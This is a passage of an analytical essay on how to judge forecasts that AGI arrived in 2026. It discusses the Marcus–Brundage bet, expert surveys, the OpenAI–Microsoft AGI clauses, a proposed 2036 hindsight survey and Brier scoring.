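If AI writes neither the books nor the screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight of the other tasks. If it has a 90 per cent chance at each and the chances are independent, its chance of succeeding at all eight is 43 per cent. The chances are probably correlated, which would make that figure higher. Brundage may therefore lose because of a bug in a long program or an invented detail in an obituary, even if nobody disputes the discoveries. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17 per cent chance in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, but that estimate is now too old to be of much use.

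Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and that Marcus fell back on them after helping to write the definition based on ten human abilities. The first objection is right, because by the bet's grading an ordinary adult could be expected to do four of the tasks and would fail the test badly. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, as the two bettors agreed, but failure would be weak evidence that a system falls short of ordinary people. The second objection is weaker, because Marcus signed the bet in 2024, before the definition appeared in 2025.

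### What experts answer when the wording changes

Surveys can cover far more experts than a panel, but their answers depend on how the questions are worded. In the 2023 survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for when machines could do every task and the median date for full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers could also do every job, so the gap is hard to justify if both questions concern what is technically possible.

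The respondents may have read the question about jobs as one about what society will allow. Forecasters on Metaculus do expect some jobs to outlast AGI for a while, with a median forecast that 39.7 per cent of Americans will be employed five years after it arrives, compared with roughly 60 per cent in recent years. Or the respondents may have found it easier to imagine machines doing "tasks" than replacing every surgeon and priest. Either way, people can quote whichever median suits the date they want for AGI. The same experts gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task by 2027. Their answers are now three years old, and asking them both questions again would be more useful than averaging the old dates.

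### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

For some years a declaration of AGI would have had legal effects. Aguilera Briones traces how the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft treated it:

| Terms | Role of AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | A finding of AGI affected Microsoft's rights | OpenAI, at least at first |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering its models through the Azure cloud lasted until AGI | OpenAI would declare it and an independent expert panel would verify it |
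| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones | No decision needed for the payments |

The 2025 version of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft came closest to creating a body with the authority to date AGI, as the NBER dates recessions. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, so they needed someone else to decide. The verdict would have been private, though, and the public could not read the whole agreement or appeal a decision.

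Neither company has publicly explained why they changed the terms in 2026, so the change doesn't show that they found AGI impossible to verify. It did remove the contractual reason to declare AGI, and with it the obvious reason for anyone to check such a declaration. A declaration in December 2025 would have affected Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to see the evidence. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, five months after the change, OpenAI could be vague without losing anything.

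### Who writes the rule and who applies it

Aguilera Briones adds a governance audit to his five criteria for definitions. It covers who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the result, who certifies it, and how revision and appeal work. He does not score the audit, and he warns that an interest in the result does not make a rule wrong. His examples include the agreement with Microsoft, but the audit works equally well for bets and forecasting questions.

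| Instrument | Author | Who gains from the verdict | Who certifies | Who may revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's stricter question | Barnett | Forecasters, through their scores, and the developer, through publicity | The developer's statement can suffice; otherwise a demonstration or Barnett's committee | The criteria name nobody |
| The ten-task bet | Marcus and Brundage, from Marcus's essays | Both men, mainly in reputation | Judges whom both accept | Both men together |
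| Market verified by OpenAI | The market's operator | Traders and OpenAI | OpenAI | The rule names nobody |
| 2025 agreement | OpenAI and Microsoft | Both companies, in opposite directions | OpenAI, then the panel | Both companies together |

The bet and the 2025 agreement are the best of these methods because each required two parties with opposed interests to accept the same judges, so neither could choose a friendly one. Metaculus's question has careful criteria, but its second route is weak because a developer that wants its system to count as AGI can supply the statement that qualifies it. The word "credible" in the rule offers some protection, but only if someone at Metaculus is willing to reject a statement from a famous company.

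### A question about hindsight that can be scored

None of these instruments tests Brockman's actual prediction, which was about how people will look back. An earlier Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, came close. It was to resolve "Yes" if industry experts agreed "in retrospect" that AI had reached that point. One trader refused to bet because "industry experts" are biased. Another bet on "No" because of the Atari game in Metaculus's criteria, which the experts might have ignored. The rule didn't specify who the experts were or what they were to judge.

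A better version could read as follows:

- *Survey.* In September 2036 a polling organisation with no stake in an AI company questions 400 people from each of three groups: researchers who have recently published at a leading machine-learning conference, historians of science and technology, and adults drawn at random from several countries.
- *Wording.* "In which year, if any, did artificial general intelligence begin?" People may name a year or answer "It has not begun", "No single year can be given" or "Don't know". The question mentions no company or model.
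- *Rule.* The forecast is correct if at least half of all respondents, in at least two of the groups, name 2025, 2026 or 2027.
- *Doubtful cases.* The exact share counts, without rounding. If nobody has run the survey by the end of 2037, the question is void.

The share and the denominator need as much care as the wording. Suppose 18 per cent of a group name a year up to 2023, 4 per cent name 2024, 6 per cent 2025, 28 per cent 2026, 14 per cent 2027 and 14 per cent a later year, while 16 per cent name no year.

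| Possible rule | Result | Has Brockman's forecast come true in this group? |
|---|---|---|
| The most common year is 2026 | 28% name it | Yes |
| The median year named is 2026 | It is | Yes |
| Half of those who name a year choose 2025–2027 | 57% | Yes |
| Half of all respondents choose 2025–2027 | 48% | No |
| Half of all respondents choose 2026 | 28% | No |

Each of these rules is defensible, and a supporter who could choose among them in 2036 would always find one that gave the result they wanted. With 400 respondents, chance can move a share near one half by about 5 percentage points either way. A result of 48 per cent should therefore be scored as "No", but historians should describe it as a near tie.

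The same survey in September 2028 would test Brockman's own forecast more directly, and the 2036 survey would show whether the verdict lasted. In both, the pollsters could give a random half of each group a definition of AGI published in 2026. If 2026 were a popular answer only among people without the definition, the likely reason would be that the word's meaning had changed. The survey would still measure only the verdict, the last of the claim's four parts, so the other three need separate questions.

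The Brier rule turns a forecast into a score. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to an event, and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

and lower is better. Suppose that a believer gives the 2036 question a 60 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent.

| Outcome | Believer's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| No | 0.36 | 0.01 |

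The rule rewards honesty. If someone really thinks the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. The same formula shows that the believer's forecast is the better one if the true probability is above 35 per cent, halfway between the two.

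But a single outcome can't reveal that probability, and the sceptic might win by luck. Even a long series of questions may separate forecasters only slightly. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a comparison on 177 questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952. Before a statistical adjustment to its probabilities, the model had scored 0.0999, behind the crowd. It is therefore better to score the believer and the sceptic on several questions, including some that resolve long before 2036. The forecasts and outcomes here are invented.

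| Question | Believer | Sceptic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| Metaculus's stricter question resolves by the end of 2030 | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| US output per person grows by 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | 30% | 5% | No |
| The 2036 survey favours 2025–2027 | 60% | 10% | No |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.175** | **0.248** | |

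The believer scores better overall despite being wrong about hindsight. The sceptic scores only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 per cent every time. But four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, because faster progress in AI would make "Yes" more likely on most of them.

### Distant dates, publicity and interested judges

A ten-year wait for a payout can make a contract's price understate how likely traders think the event is. If money can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a dollar in 2036 is worth about 61 cents in 2026. A trader who is 70 per cent sure of "Yes" should then pay no more than 43 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, and anyone who reads the price as a probability would think the trader only 43 per cent sure. A market that pays interest on stakes avoids this problem. Scoring forecasts without money avoids it too,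 but then few people will keep a forecast up to date for a decade.

Publicity is a more serious problem for this question than for most, because Brockman's forecast may help to fulfil itself. If every history of AI quotes "Welcome to the AGI era", people may answer 2026 because they remember the slogan. The pollsters could test for this by showing half of the respondents a list of what AI systems could do each year, with company and model names removed. If 2026 were much more popular among those who had not seen the list, the most likely explanation would be the fame of the launch.

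The judges may also have something to gain. Many machine-learning researchers in 2036 will work for AI companies or own shares in them, and a historian may have written a book that begins with Astra. The survey should ask about such interests and publish the results with and without the people who have them. Replacing people with AI judges would not remove the problem. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster uses two AI models, Sol and Fable, to help check her predictions, which is an easy way to grade a long list. But Sol is an OpenAI model, and a later OpenAI model would be a poor choice to judge whether OpenAI had created the first AGI.
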